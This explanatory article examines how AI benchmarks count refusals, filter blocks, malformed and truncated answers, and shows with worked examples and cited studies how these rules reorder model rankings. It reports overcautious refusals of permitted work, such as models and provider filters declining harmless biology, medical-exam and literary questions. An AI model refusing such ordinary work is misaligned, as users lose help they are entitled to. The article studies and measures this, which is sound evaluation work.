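# How benchmarks count refusals and badly formatted answers, and what this does to comparisons between AI models

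## What happens between a test question and its mark?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks come with an answer key or a program that tests the result, and most report each system's accuracy, the share of questions it got right, as its main score. AI companies quote these numbers when they release a model, and outsiders use them to judge which model is ahead.

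The AI models being tested are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A single run can involve thousands of questions, so evaluators use a harness, software that sends the questions, collects the responses and marks them. The harness can mark only the text a model returns, not what the model knows, and a correct answer can be lost or never written at several points in the process.

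### One question, stage by stage

A biology exam could include this made-up question: which enzyme copies the genome of the influenza virus? The options are A) DNA polymerase, B) reverse transcriptase, C) RNA-dependent RNA polymerase and D) RNA polymerase II. The correct answer is C.

The harness first puts the question in a prompt, which includes an instruction about the form of the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, gives a typical instruction in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The last line of the response must consist of "Answer:" and a letter. The model must therefore both find the enzyme and write that line.

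Commercial models run on their provider's computers, where an input filter may check the prompt before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that monitor requests to one of the company's Claude models, and the model's responses, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic concedes that they sometimes block legitimate requests. Its *Refusals and fallback* warns that, on the company's newer models, beneficial work in the life sciences can set off the biology filter. A harmless textbook question about a virus shares some vocabulary with dangerous questions.

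If the prompt gets through, the model writes its response, up to a length limit. Artificial Analysis allows 16,384 tokens for models that answer directly. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, get as many as their maker permits. An output filter may block the response. According to Anthropic, this can happen before any text appears or partway through, and developers should discard any partial response.

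The next step is answer extraction, which picks the final answer out of a response by fixed rules or with a second model. Artificial Analysis searches for the "Answer:" line first. If that fails, it tries eight looser patterns in turn, including a letter in a LaTeX box, the words "answer is" before a letter, and a lone letter at the end. It takes the last match, because models sometimes correct themselves. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of questions from Japanese licensing exams for health professions, uses a similar series of rules with two safeguards. It rejects any letter or number that is not an option for that question, and it credits a response that consists of an option's full text. Questions without options usually need a second model. On HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the second model is told to write "None" if the response contains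 no final answer.

The comparison with the key is mechanical, and it can go wrong in small ways. For calculation questions, Xun and colleagues strip out everything except the digits, so that "9.0" turns into 90 and fails to match 9. (The exams ask for whole numbers, so this bites only when a model adds decimals.)

Last, the harness averages the marks. Inspect, a harness maintained by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), converts the marks to numbers by default before it computes accuracy. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, "correct" becomes 1.0, "partial" becomes 0.5, and both "incorrect" and "no answer" become 0.0, so the accuracy score doesn't distinguish missing answers from wrong ones.

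The simplest answer format a benchmark can require is an option letter. Competition mathematics tests often require the result inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. Some tests require JSON, a notation of named fields and brackets that other programs can read. In ITBench-AA, for example, the model has to give its diagnosis of a computer fault in JSON. In AutomationBench-AA, the model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that make other software do something, and the harness then checks the state of the simulated business apps. FrontierCode 2.0 requires a code patch, a change to the files of an existing program, and runs hidden tests on it.

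The more structure an answer format has, the more ways a model can break it. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic puzzles, compares answers with the key line by line, so a model that leaves out one line can lose credit for the correct answers that follow.

### Six responses to the same question

Suppose the harness sends the influenza question six times and gets six different results.

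| What comes back | Type of outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences of reasoning, then "Answer: C" | Correct answer | 1 |
| Two sentences of reasoning, then "Answer: B" | Wrong answer | 0 |
| "The virus copies its genome with RNA-dependent RNA polymerase." | Malformed answer | 0 |
| "I can't help with questions about how viruses replicate." | Refusal, written by the model | 0 |
| An empty message with a stop code for safety | Refusal, by provider block | 0 |
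| "Influenza makes no DNA from its RNA, which rules out", and then nothing | Truncation | 0 |

These marks follow the usual rule. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* keeps wrong, badly formatted, refused and empty responses in the denominator and by default scores each 0.0. Xun and colleagues do the same so that every model faces the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. The result is strict accuracy, correct answers divided by all questions, which is one in six here.

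Only one of the five responses that scored zero gives a wrong answer. The sentence about polymerase names the right enzyme, but it is a malformed answer. This means the response is complete, but the marking program cannot find an answer in the required form. A truncation is a response that hits the output limit before it gives an answer.

A refusal is a response in which the system declines a task on grounds of policy or safety. Either the model writes the refusal, or the provider blocks the request with a filter around the model. A provider block usually returns a stop code, a short label for why the response ended, with little or no text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a natural finish, for the output limit and for a refusal. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models give away dangerous biomedical details, records written refusals and provider blocks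 separately because a block doesn't show what the model would have written. Its main analysis labels a block as disclosing nothing, the safest possible result, whereas a biology exam would count the same empty message as a failure.

A model can also reply that it does not know the answer. This is an abstention rather than a refusal, because the reason is ignorance and not policy, though usage varies. When Xun and colleagues removed the pictures from picture questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty list of answers and a note that the figure was missing. The paper calls this a "calibrated refusal", but we count it as an abstention because the models lacked the picture and no policy stopped them from answering. These replies also scored zero.

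The extraction rule can blur these types before anyone counts them. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect's marker for prompts that ask for an "ANSWER:" line records a format failure when the line is absent, which fairly describes the polymerase sentence. Artificial Analysis uses looser patterns. Taken literally, the last of them accepts any capital letter followed by a character that is not a letter, digit or underscore. In the polymerase sentence it matches the final letter of "RNA" and returns option A, so the log shows a wrong answer where the model gave the right one. The written refusal begins with "I", so on a test with ten options, A to J, the same pattern would return option I, and the refusal would earn a point whenever that option was correct.

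### Cannot, will not, unreadable

A model can score zero for three main reasons: it cannot do the task, it refuses to, or it does the task in a form the marker cannot read. Evaluators can observe the outcome type but must infer the reason from it, and some of these inferences are unreliable.

A wrong answer is the best evidence that a model cannot do something, but a single one is weak evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, asking each question six times. Its strictest measure requires a model to be right on all 16 tries, spread over four related questions. On average, about half of what the models lost on this measure came from questions that they were able to answer, since they got them right on some tries, but did not answer correctly every time.

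A refusal gives evidence about whether a model is willing to answer a question, but almost none about whether it can. A block by the provider isn't evidence about the model's willingness either, because an input filter can stop a question before the model receives it.

A malformed answer shows only that the model did not respond in the format needed for marking. Someone has to read the response to find out whether its content was right. How often answers are malformed depends on the model and the marking rule. *BERT-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study of marking methods, reports that a fixed text pattern could not extract an answer from 83% of the responses of one small model, EuroLLM 1.7B, on the science test GPQA, compared with about 1% for Falcon-3 7B.

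Truncation fits none of the three well. The model may have been one line from the answer or making no progress, and more tokens would have helped only in the first case.

Some failures have nothing to do with the model being tested, such as a dropped connection or an unusable response from the model that does the marking. Inspect leaves a question out of the average if the marking model's grade is unreadable, while Xun and colleagues count every technical failure as incorrect. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and then has a person review it.

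### What a column of accuracies leaves out

Wrong answers, refusals and unreadable responses that score zero all lower the average equally. Many mixtures of them produce the same average, so a reader who has only the scores cannot tell why a model lost marks.

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gives enough detail to show this happening. The benchmark gives a model a bundle of old letters, receipts and logbook notes with a logic puzzle hidden in them. One of its scores, from 0 to 1, measures how accurately the model reconstructs the facts, and a puzzle that gets no response scores 0. Three models had almost the same score, and a fourth scored much lower.

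| Model | Score over all 600 puzzles | Blocked by a filter | Lost in transport | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.633 | 0 | 34 | 565 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.628 | 0 | 157 | 443 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.625 | 206 | 1 | 393 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.023 | 585 | 1 | 14 |

GLM-4.7-Flash responded to nearly every puzzle but got many wrong. Kimi K3 left a quarter of its puzzles unanswered because of technical failures, and Claude Fable 5 left a third unanswered because of its provider's filter. When only the answered puzzles are averaged, the three models are no longer tied and score roughly 0.67, 0.85 and 0.95, respectively.

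Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on each of the 14 puzzles that got past the filter, several of them among the hardest. Eisner concludes that the filter was blocking the text and not the capability. That seems right, but the 14 puzzles are not a random sample. They show that the model can solve puzzles of this kind, but not how many of the other 586 it would have solved. Eisner treats such scores as lower bounds and compares a leaderboard that ignores refusals to "a table with a hidden column".

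Kelly and colleagues sorted all 5,823 failed responses in their test and found that 95% were wrong answers, 3% refusals, 2% truncations and 0.1% harness errors. They counted only provider blocks as refusals. A refusal in the model's own words would count as a wrong answer, but the model declined to give a definite answer in only about 4% of those. A low score on that test therefore mostly means wrong answers. Yet both benchmarks use innocuous material, everyday questions in one and shipping records and hotel letters in the other, so a harmless subject doesn't guarantee that providers' filters had no effect on the scores.

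## How does the rule for missing answers change a ranking?

When a test has finished, the evaluator has a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, and some cells contain no usable answer. Somebody has to decide how those cells count. Practice varies even within one specialty. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares methods of measuring how persuasive language models are, finds no common protocol for refusals in its field. Evaluators can choose among at least seven rules:

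- Score the question zero, as Xun and colleagues do, which gives strict accuracy.
- Drop the question. It leaves that model's denominator, and the score becomes accuracy on answered questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tests whether models can pick the right option in law exams without seeing the question, drops unreadable responses in this way.
- Retry. The harness sends the question again, and another rule takes over if every attempt fails. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, Claude Fable 5's records show three attempts at each question that came back blank, and the human markers then gave the blanks zero.
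- Use a fallback. A second model answers whatever the first one refuses. The result is a composite score, because it credits the tested system with another model's answers.
- Credit a random guess. On a question with four options, a missing answer earns a quarter of a point, the average result of guessing blindly.
- Compare on common support. The evaluator keeps only the questions that every compared model answered.
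- Report bounds. The evaluator computes the score twice, once with every missing answer wrong and once with every missing answer right, and publishes both.

Some evaluators use more than one rule for missing answers. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives models ordinary multiple-choice questions and then the same questions with the correct option removed. It counts a response with no valid option letter as wrong in the first part but excludes it from the denominator in the second.

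### Two models and 200 questions

Suppose two models take the same test of 200 questions. The models and all their results are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 160 | 198 |
| Correct answers | 144 | 158 |
| Refusals | 30 | 0 |
| Malformed answers | 10 | 2 |

A's strict accuracy is 72% (144/200) and B's is 79% (158/200). If the evaluator drops the missing answers, A's accuracy rises to 90% (144/160) and B's to 79.8% (158/198). B leads by 7 points under the first rule and A leads by about 10 under the second, although the responses are the same.

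Coverage, the share of questions with a readable answer, connects the two scores. If N is the number of questions, R the number of readable answers and C the number of correct ones, then

$$\frac{C}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{C}{R}$$

Strict accuracy equals coverage times accuracy on answered questions. For A that is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and for B it is 0.99 × 0.798 = 0.79. Strict accuracy therefore cannot exceed coverage. Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 14 of the 600 puzzles in *EnigmaForge*, so its score could not have been higher than about 0.023, even if all 14 answers were correct.

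The formula also gives the exact condition for a reversal. Write a for accuracy on answered questions and c for coverage, and suppose that A is the more accurate model on what it answers. A still ranks below B on strict accuracy when c_A × a_A is smaller than c_B × a_B. Dividing both sides by c_A × a_B gives

$$\frac{a_A}{a_B} < \frac{c_B}{c_A}$$

So A ranks below B when the ratio of A's accuracy to B's is smaller than the ratio of B's coverage to A's. In the example, the accuracy ratio is 1.13 and the coverage ratio is 1.24, so A ranks below B. At the same 90% accuracy, A would have needed 176 readable answers to rank above B.

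The rule for refusals determines whether Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5 ranks higher on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exams. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals separately for MedQA and seven other medical benchmarks. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, and GPT-5 refused none. On the questions it answered, Fable 5 scored 96.6%, slightly above GPT-5's 96.0%. Under strict accuracy, which counts refusals as wrong, GPT-5 still scored 96.0% but Fable 5 scored 79.7%. GPT-5 ranks higher under this rule because its coverage was 1.21 times Fable 5's, while Fable 5's accuracy on answered questions was only about 1.01 times GPT-5's.

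On MedXpertQA Text, a harder set of specialist questions, Fable 5 refused 12.4% of the questions but ranked first whether refusals were counted as wrong or left out. It scored 57.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 66.1% on the questions it answered, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5. Fable 5 stayed ahead under both rules because its accuracy on answered questions was 1.21 times GPT-5's, while GPT-5 answered only 1.14 times as many questions.

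Refusals are therefore most likely to reverse a ranking on tests where the best models have nearly the same accuracy. With the MedQA accuracies above, eight refusals would have been enough to put Fable 5 behind GPT-5.

The other rules give A and B yet more scores:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 72% | 79% | B |
| Drop the question | 90% | 79.8% | A |
| Credit a random guess (four options) | 77% | 79.3% | B |
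| Fallback solves 24 of A's 30 refusals | 84% | 79% | A |
| Report bounds | 72–92% | 79–80% | Undecided |

Retries are not in the table because their effect depends on why the first attempt failed. They help when the outcome varies between attempts, as it often does with formatting. If retries turned A's ten malformed answers into nine correct ones and one wrong one, A would reach 76.5%. Retries do little against a filter that blocks the same text every time.

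The fallback model brings A to 168 correct answers, or 84%, but this score is the combined result of two models. In this example, the fallback model solves 80% of the 30 questions it receives, about as well as B does on the whole test. If it had solved only 13 of them, A would have stayed behind B.

Strict accuracy and accuracy on answered questions also measure different things. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* says that scoring each refusal as zero describes the model as deployed, while leaving refusals out describes it when it attempts the task. Someone who plans to use A without modifying it should expect 72%. The 90% is harder to interpret as a measure of what A can do, because it covers only questions that A, or its provider, selected.

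### When dropped questions bias the score

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly because people skip questions in surveys. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. The field now usually distinguishes three cases, though their definitions have shifted. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), several authors cited Rubin for a definition that differs from his, and his paper did not mention "missing completely at random".

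For a benchmark, the three cases are roughly as follows.

- Missing completely at random: the gaps have nothing to do with the questions or with whether the model would have answered correctly. A dropped connection is the obvious example. Leaving out these questions makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it.
- Missing at random: the gaps depend on something the evaluator can see, such as the subject, but within each subject they are unrelated to whether the model would have been right. The plain average is biased, and the evaluator can correct it.
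- Missing not at random: even within a subject, the model would have done better or worse on the missing questions than on the others. The evaluator cannot correct for this from the answers alone.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies these cases to tables of benchmark results. It lists safety refusals, along with network delays and rate limits, as causes of completely random gaps, but it also gives questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of gaps that are not random.

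The first classification is hard to defend because refusals tend to cluster by subject. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Step 1 questions, which cover basic science, made up 92.3% of the MedQA questions Fable 5 refused, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. Fable 5 therefore refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest.

To see how clustering affects a score, suppose that 40 of the 200 questions in the example are about virology and that all 30 of A's refusals are on those questions.

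| | Virology (40 questions) | Other subjects (160 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 correct of 10 answered (60%) | 138 correct of 150 answered (92%) |
| Model B | 20 correct of 40 answered (50%) | 138 correct of 158 answered (87%) |

Both models score lower on virology than on other subjects. Virology makes up 20% of the test but only 6% of the questions that A answered, so A's 90% is an average over an easier set of questions than B answered. An evaluator can correct for this by giving each subject its original weight. A then gets 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 92% = 85.6%, and B gets 79.9% by the same calculation. A still leads, but by about 6 points instead of 10.

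This correction assumes that A would have done as well on the 30 virology questions it refused as on the 10 it answered. If the filter let through only the simplest textbook questions, 60% is too high. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the assumption that data are missing at random "non-refutable", since only the missing answers could contradict it. He also proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that a conclusion is less credible the stronger the assumptions behind it.

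Bounds avoid the assumption. The share of all questions that a model would get right has two parts:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered})\,P(\text{answered}) + P(\text{correct} \mid \text{missing})\,P(\text{missing})$$

The test results give every term except P(correct | missing), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower bound, which is strict accuracy. Setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, which is higher by the share of missing answers, or 1 minus coverage. Accuracy on answered questions lies between the bounds because it is the result of assuming the model would have done equally well on the missing questions. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed for surveys that a single estimate generally requires untestable assumptions about the people who did not respond, but bounds can be calculated without such assumptions.

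A's bounds run from 144/200 to 184/200 and contain all of B's, so the results alone don't show which model would score higher if both answered every question. A would certainly score lower than B if it could solve no more than 13 of its 40 missing questions, and certainly score higher if it could solve 17 or more. B is the more capable model only if A, which was right on 90% of the questions it answered, would be right on fewer than half of the rest. That is possible if the questions A refused were very hard, but it would take some evidence to show this.

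The statistician William Cochran had considered such bounds for surveys by 1953 but gave up on them because they were often too wide to be useful. They are very narrow when few answers are missing. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition, one model had a single missing response out of 500, which put its score between 51.4% and 51.6%. That benchmark treats only technical failures as missing and counts unreadable outputs as wrong under both bounds. If the evaluator in the example likewise counted malformed answers as wrong and treated only refusals as missing, A's range would narrow to 72–87% and B's score would be exactly 79%.

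Dropped responses sometimes contain what the test is meant to measure. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models questions about people with mental health conditions, some described as American and some as North Korean. In one set, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none. Many bias studies remove refusals before they score the text, which would have hidden this unequal treatment here.

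Putting the refusals back did not help either. Kashif and colleagues scored them with seven automatic measures of bias, and none detected the difference in refusals. Several measures rated polite refusals as clean because they contain little offensive language, which made the North Korean questions look less affected by bias than before. When a lower score is better, counting a refusal as zero works in the model's favor.

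### What common support repairs

An evaluator can compare models on the same questions by counting only those that every model answered. Suppose that B's two malformed answers were on questions that A also failed to answer. The comparison then uses the 160 questions that A answered. If B got 136 of them right, A scores 90% and B scores 85%. Half of A's original 10-point lead came from counting B's answers to questions that A skipped.

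On MedQA, Fable 5's score of 96.6% covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while GPT-5's 96.0% covers all 1,273. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models all got 215 right. Only 36 of the 258 were wrong answers, so all three models must have been right on at least 179 of the 222 refused questions. GPT-5 therefore scored between 95.1% and 99.2% on the questions that Fable 5 answered, depending on how many of the other 43 refused questions it got right. The published figures don't establish which of the two was more accurate on the same questions.

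Common support ensures that models are compared on the same questions, but it gives no information about the questions it removes. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a comparison of language models' values with those of Europeans, kept only survey questions that all its models answered. This removed just eight questions, but most of them were about controversial topics or specific institutions. Controversial questions arguably matter more than most in a comparison of values. Four of the eight were also among the questions that human respondents had skipped most often.

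When models are scored only on the questions they all answered, the model that refuses most has the most influence on which questions remain. Adding Claude Fable 5.1 to an *EnigmaForge* comparison would leave at most 14 puzzles and change every other model's score, even though those models' responses would be the same.

Excluding many prompts sometimes has little effect on a ranking. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to their users' beliefs, compared eight leading models on the 2,434 of 5,001 conversational prompts that remained usable for all of them. Only three models changed places, and they had already been statistically tied. On a second type of prompt, again with about half remaining, the ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence that the ranking was not caused by some models having more missing answers than others, though it can't show how the models would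 have compared on the excluded prompts.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, warns that rewording a prompt can change whether a model answers at all. If an evaluator compares two wordings using only the answered questions, the two results may cover different questions.

### Tests that require repeated success

So far, each missing answer has lost a model at most one point. A model can lose much more on tests that group several answers and give credit only if all are correct.

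*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark about reasoning with people's preferences, has 8,640 tasks in 1,440 groups of six. One model ran out of tokens on 185 tasks (2.1%), which affected 144 groups (10%).

| | Truncations scored zero | Incomplete tasks or groups dropped | Truncations scored correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks correct | 83.5% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| All six tasks correct | 34.9% | 38.7% | 36.5% |

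For single tasks, dropping truncated answers always gives a score between the bounds. For groups, dropping the incomplete ones gives 38.7%, which is higher than the model would have scored if every truncated answer had been right. In 120 of the 144 incomplete groups, the model had already given a wrong answer to another task, so dropping these groups removes known failures from the denominator.

Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, requires even more consistency. Kelly and colleagues arranged its prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but test the same skill. With six responses to every prompt, each model gave 3,264 responses. The main score is the chance that 16 responses from a family, four drawn at random from the six for each prompt, are all correct. If c_j is the number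 of correct responses to prompt j, a family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A family with 24 correct responses scores 1. If one of those responses were a refusal instead, its prompt would have five correct responses out of six. Only five of the 15 ways to draw four responses from those six avoid the refusal, so the family's score would drop to 1/3. A second refusal on the same prompt would lower the score to 1/15, and a third would lower it to zero. The first refusal lowers the model's ordinary accuracy by 0.03 percentage points but its average family score by 0.49 percentage points, 16 times as much.

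Wrong answers also lower the family score more than they lower ordinary accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in ordinary accuracy and 29.4 points behind in the family score.

Kelly and colleagues count only wrong answers as model errors, but they also score refusals, truncations and harness errors as failures. Refusals made up 3% of all failures, and all came from Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its 3,264 responses, or about 53 times. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its ordinary accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but it raises its family score by 4.4 points, from 63.0% to 67.4%.

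The difference would have been much larger if the refusals had been spread evenly. With an independent 1.6% chance of refusal for each response, the probability of 16 responses without a refusal is 0.984 to the power of 16, or about 0.77. About 23% of families would then have contained at least one refusal, and the score would have fallen from 67.4% to roughly 52%.

Only six families, 4.4% of the total, had a refusal in any of their 24 responses. If the refusals had been spread evenly, about 32% of families would have had at least one. In those six families, the provider blocked more than a third of the responses. Clustering biases accuracy on answered questions, but here it also limited the damage, because several refusals in the same family can make it fail only once.

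Kelly and colleagues then counted every refusal, truncated answer and harness error as correct, which gives an upper bound on each model's score. The table shows only the models ranked 8th to 16th, so it omits the many stronger models from the same families as GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini.

| Model | Family score | With all non-answers counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 76.4% | 76.4% |
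| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 41.6% | 45.6% |

Only three pairs of neighboring models swap places: Fable 5.2 passes GPT-6.1 Terra, Sonnet 5.5 passes Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and Haiku 5.5 passes Gemini 3.6 Flash. Haiku gains mainly because 2.0% of its responses were truncated, while only 0.1% were refusals. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gain the most points but keep their ranks because the models above them are too far ahead. The three swaps are well within the margin of error. Each of the six models has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 or 8 points, and after the change none of the three pairs is separated by much more than one point.

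## How can evaluators tell a refusal from a malformed answer?

The example of Models A and B assumed that 30 of A's missing answers were refusals and 10 were malformed. In a real test, evaluators have to sort the missing answers. Many then apply a different rule to each type, so a sorting mistake changes the score. To tell the types apart, evaluators can use the stop code returned with the response and the text of the response, if there is any.

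### Stop codes

A stop code is the easiest evidence to use, but providers use different codes. According to *JudgeSense*, Anthropic returns "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's interface return "content_filter", and Google returns "SAFETY" or, for text too close to existing material, "RECITATION". A harness that recognizes only one provider's code will report a refusal rate of zero for all the others and count their blocked responses as other failures. *JudgeSense* therefore checks every response against a single list covering all providers, and it saves the original code so that other researchers can reclassify the responses.

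Some content filters return an error instead of a stop code. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* tests whether AI agents decline harmful requests. According to its documentation, the company's own content filter can reject a prompt with error 400, the web's general code for a bad request. A harness could easily log that as a technical fault. In this test, the filter blocks the model that grades the agent, not the agent itself, so DataRobot records the result as inconclusive instead of zero.

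The larger problem is that stop codes don't identify refusals the model writes itself, because these responses end normally and carry the same code as a correct answer.

Stop codes do help evaluators identify truncation, which can look like bad formatting. *JudgeSense* gave every model the same limit of 1,024 tokens, partly so that models that begin with a preamble would not be cut off.

### Refusal phrases

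The easiest way to find written refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm unable to". The made-up influenza question from the first section shows how this method can fail. Suppose the evaluator searches for "I can't" and also checks the stop code.

| Response | Stop code | Phrase search | Actual type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Refusal | No match | Refusal, by provider block |
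| "I can't help with questions about how viruses replicate." | Normal | Match | Refusal, written by the model |
| "For safety reasons, please take this question to a virologist." | Normal | No match | Refusal, written by the model |
| "I can't tell which of these is right." | Normal | Match | Abstention |
| "I can't see a DNA enzyme doing this. It must be the RNA-dependent one." | Normal | Match | Malformed answer |

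The two methods together find the first two refusals but miss the third. The phrase search also labels an abstention and a correct but malformed answer as refusals. A longer list of phrases would catch more refusals but also produce more false alarms.

*The LALA Benchmark* contains real responses that show how a search for common refusal phrases could discard a useful answer or miss a refusal. In one question, the user misunderstands a folk song's metaphor and therefore asks for lewd anime suggestions. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B declined to recommend any but explained the metaphor, so a phrase search could discard an answer that deserved grading. Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took it as a possible sign of suicidal intent and, for safety reasons, offered crisis advice instead of answering the literary question.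 A phrase search could miss that reply because it may not have contained any of the usual phrases.

### A second model, or a person

Evaluators can use a second model to classify each response as a whole. In QCRI's *OR Bench*, a test that uses safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B labels each response "Accepted" or "Refused". The score is the share accepted.

If evaluators can only label a response as a refusal or not, they have to choose one label even when the model declines part of a task and does the rest. Such partial responses are common in some fields. *RefusalBench*, a 2026 test of how models respond to biology research prompts, found that nine of 18 models gave hedged, partial help on its riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no measure of refusal cannot detect. Its main refusal rate includes both direct and indirect refusals, whereas *JudgeSense* counts only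 what the provider flags, so their refusal rates measure different things.

Finer scales avoid this problem but make the labels less stable. *JudgeSense* measured the stability of 25 models used as judges, though on other tasks than spotting refusals. Each judge received 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Judges also got the same instruction twice, because a model may disagree with itself even when nothing has changed. The cost of rewording is the difference between the two agreement rates:

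$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on repeats}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. Averaged over the judges with usable results, rewording lowered consistency by 18.1 percentage points on this five-point scale and by 5.7 on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. Grouping the coherence ratings into high and low reduced the drop to 7.4 percentage points. A judge that sorts responses into "refused" and "answered" probably has a similar weakness, so a refusal rate measured this way could shift by a few points if someone edited the judge's instructions.

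People can usually tell an indirect refusal from a clumsy answer, and researchers often treat human labels as the standard. *XSTest* pairs harmless prompts with dangerous lookalikes, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the test, its original evaluation used a four-level scale with labels from two human annotators and GPT-4. But reading answers is slow. Six experts marked all 4,012 answers in the main run of *The LALA Benchmark*, but each answer got only one human score, so we can't calculate how often the experts would have disagreed. *JudgeSense* produced 31,194 records, too many for most teams to read. A reasonable compromise is for people to read the responses where automatic methods disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.

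Neither a person nor a second model can do anything with an empty response. For those, the logs are the only evidence.

### What common harnesses do by default

Many published scores come from one of three harnesses: Inspect, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and Stanford University's HELM. On questions with a correct answer, all three normally give both refusals and malformed answers a score of zero.

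On multiple-choice tests, lm-evaluation-harness usually avoids the problem. It picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model writes no text that could contain a refusal or a formatting mistake. This requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial providers don't supply. For written answers, the harness searches the response for a text pattern. In its 2025 releases, the standard pattern filter substitutes "[invalid]" if it finds no match. That never matches the answer key, so a malformed answer, a written refusal and an empty message all score zero.

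HELM's 2025 code replaces provider blocks with an empty response, which it scores like any other. Inspect converts the providers' stop codes into its own set, which uses "content_filter" for a block by any provider, and records the code in its log. Evaluators can therefore use the log to separate blocks from formatting failures, which the published score doesn't distinguish because both count as zero.

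### One thousand calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5

*JudgeSense* shows how large the resulting error can be. One of its tasks presents a query and two passages from TREC-COVID, a collection of medical literature on Covid-19, and asks which passage is more relevant, A or B. Each of the 250 items appears with the passages in both orders and under two wordings, so each judge receives 1,000 calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded as follows.

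| Outcome | Calls |
|---|---|
| Verdict, A or B | 583 |
| Refusal, flagged by the provider | 249 |
| Malformed answer | 168 |

A harness that merged the last two rows would report a format failure rate of 41.7% for Sonnet. But 249 of those cases were refusals, which contained no answer to format. Of the 751 responses Sonnet completed, 168 (22.4%) were malformed, which is still a poor result for a task that requires a single letter. On the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave malformed answers 1% of the time and had no refusals, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the time and gave no malformed answers.

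Sonnet refused 249 of the 1,000 calls, or 24.9%, but the paper gives its refusal rate as 24.7% and does not explain the difference. The higher figure fits the paper's other numbers better, because 247 refusals would leave 753 completed responses and a malformed rate of 22.3%, not the published 22.4%.

*JudgeSense* measures how often a judge reaches the same verdict under two wordings. It counts a malformed answer as a disagreement, because the judge completed a response but the parser could not read it. It excludes refusals, because they leave no verdict to compare. Counting a refusal as a disagreement would imply that the judge had reached two conflicting verdicts. Treating "refused" as a third verdict would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score.

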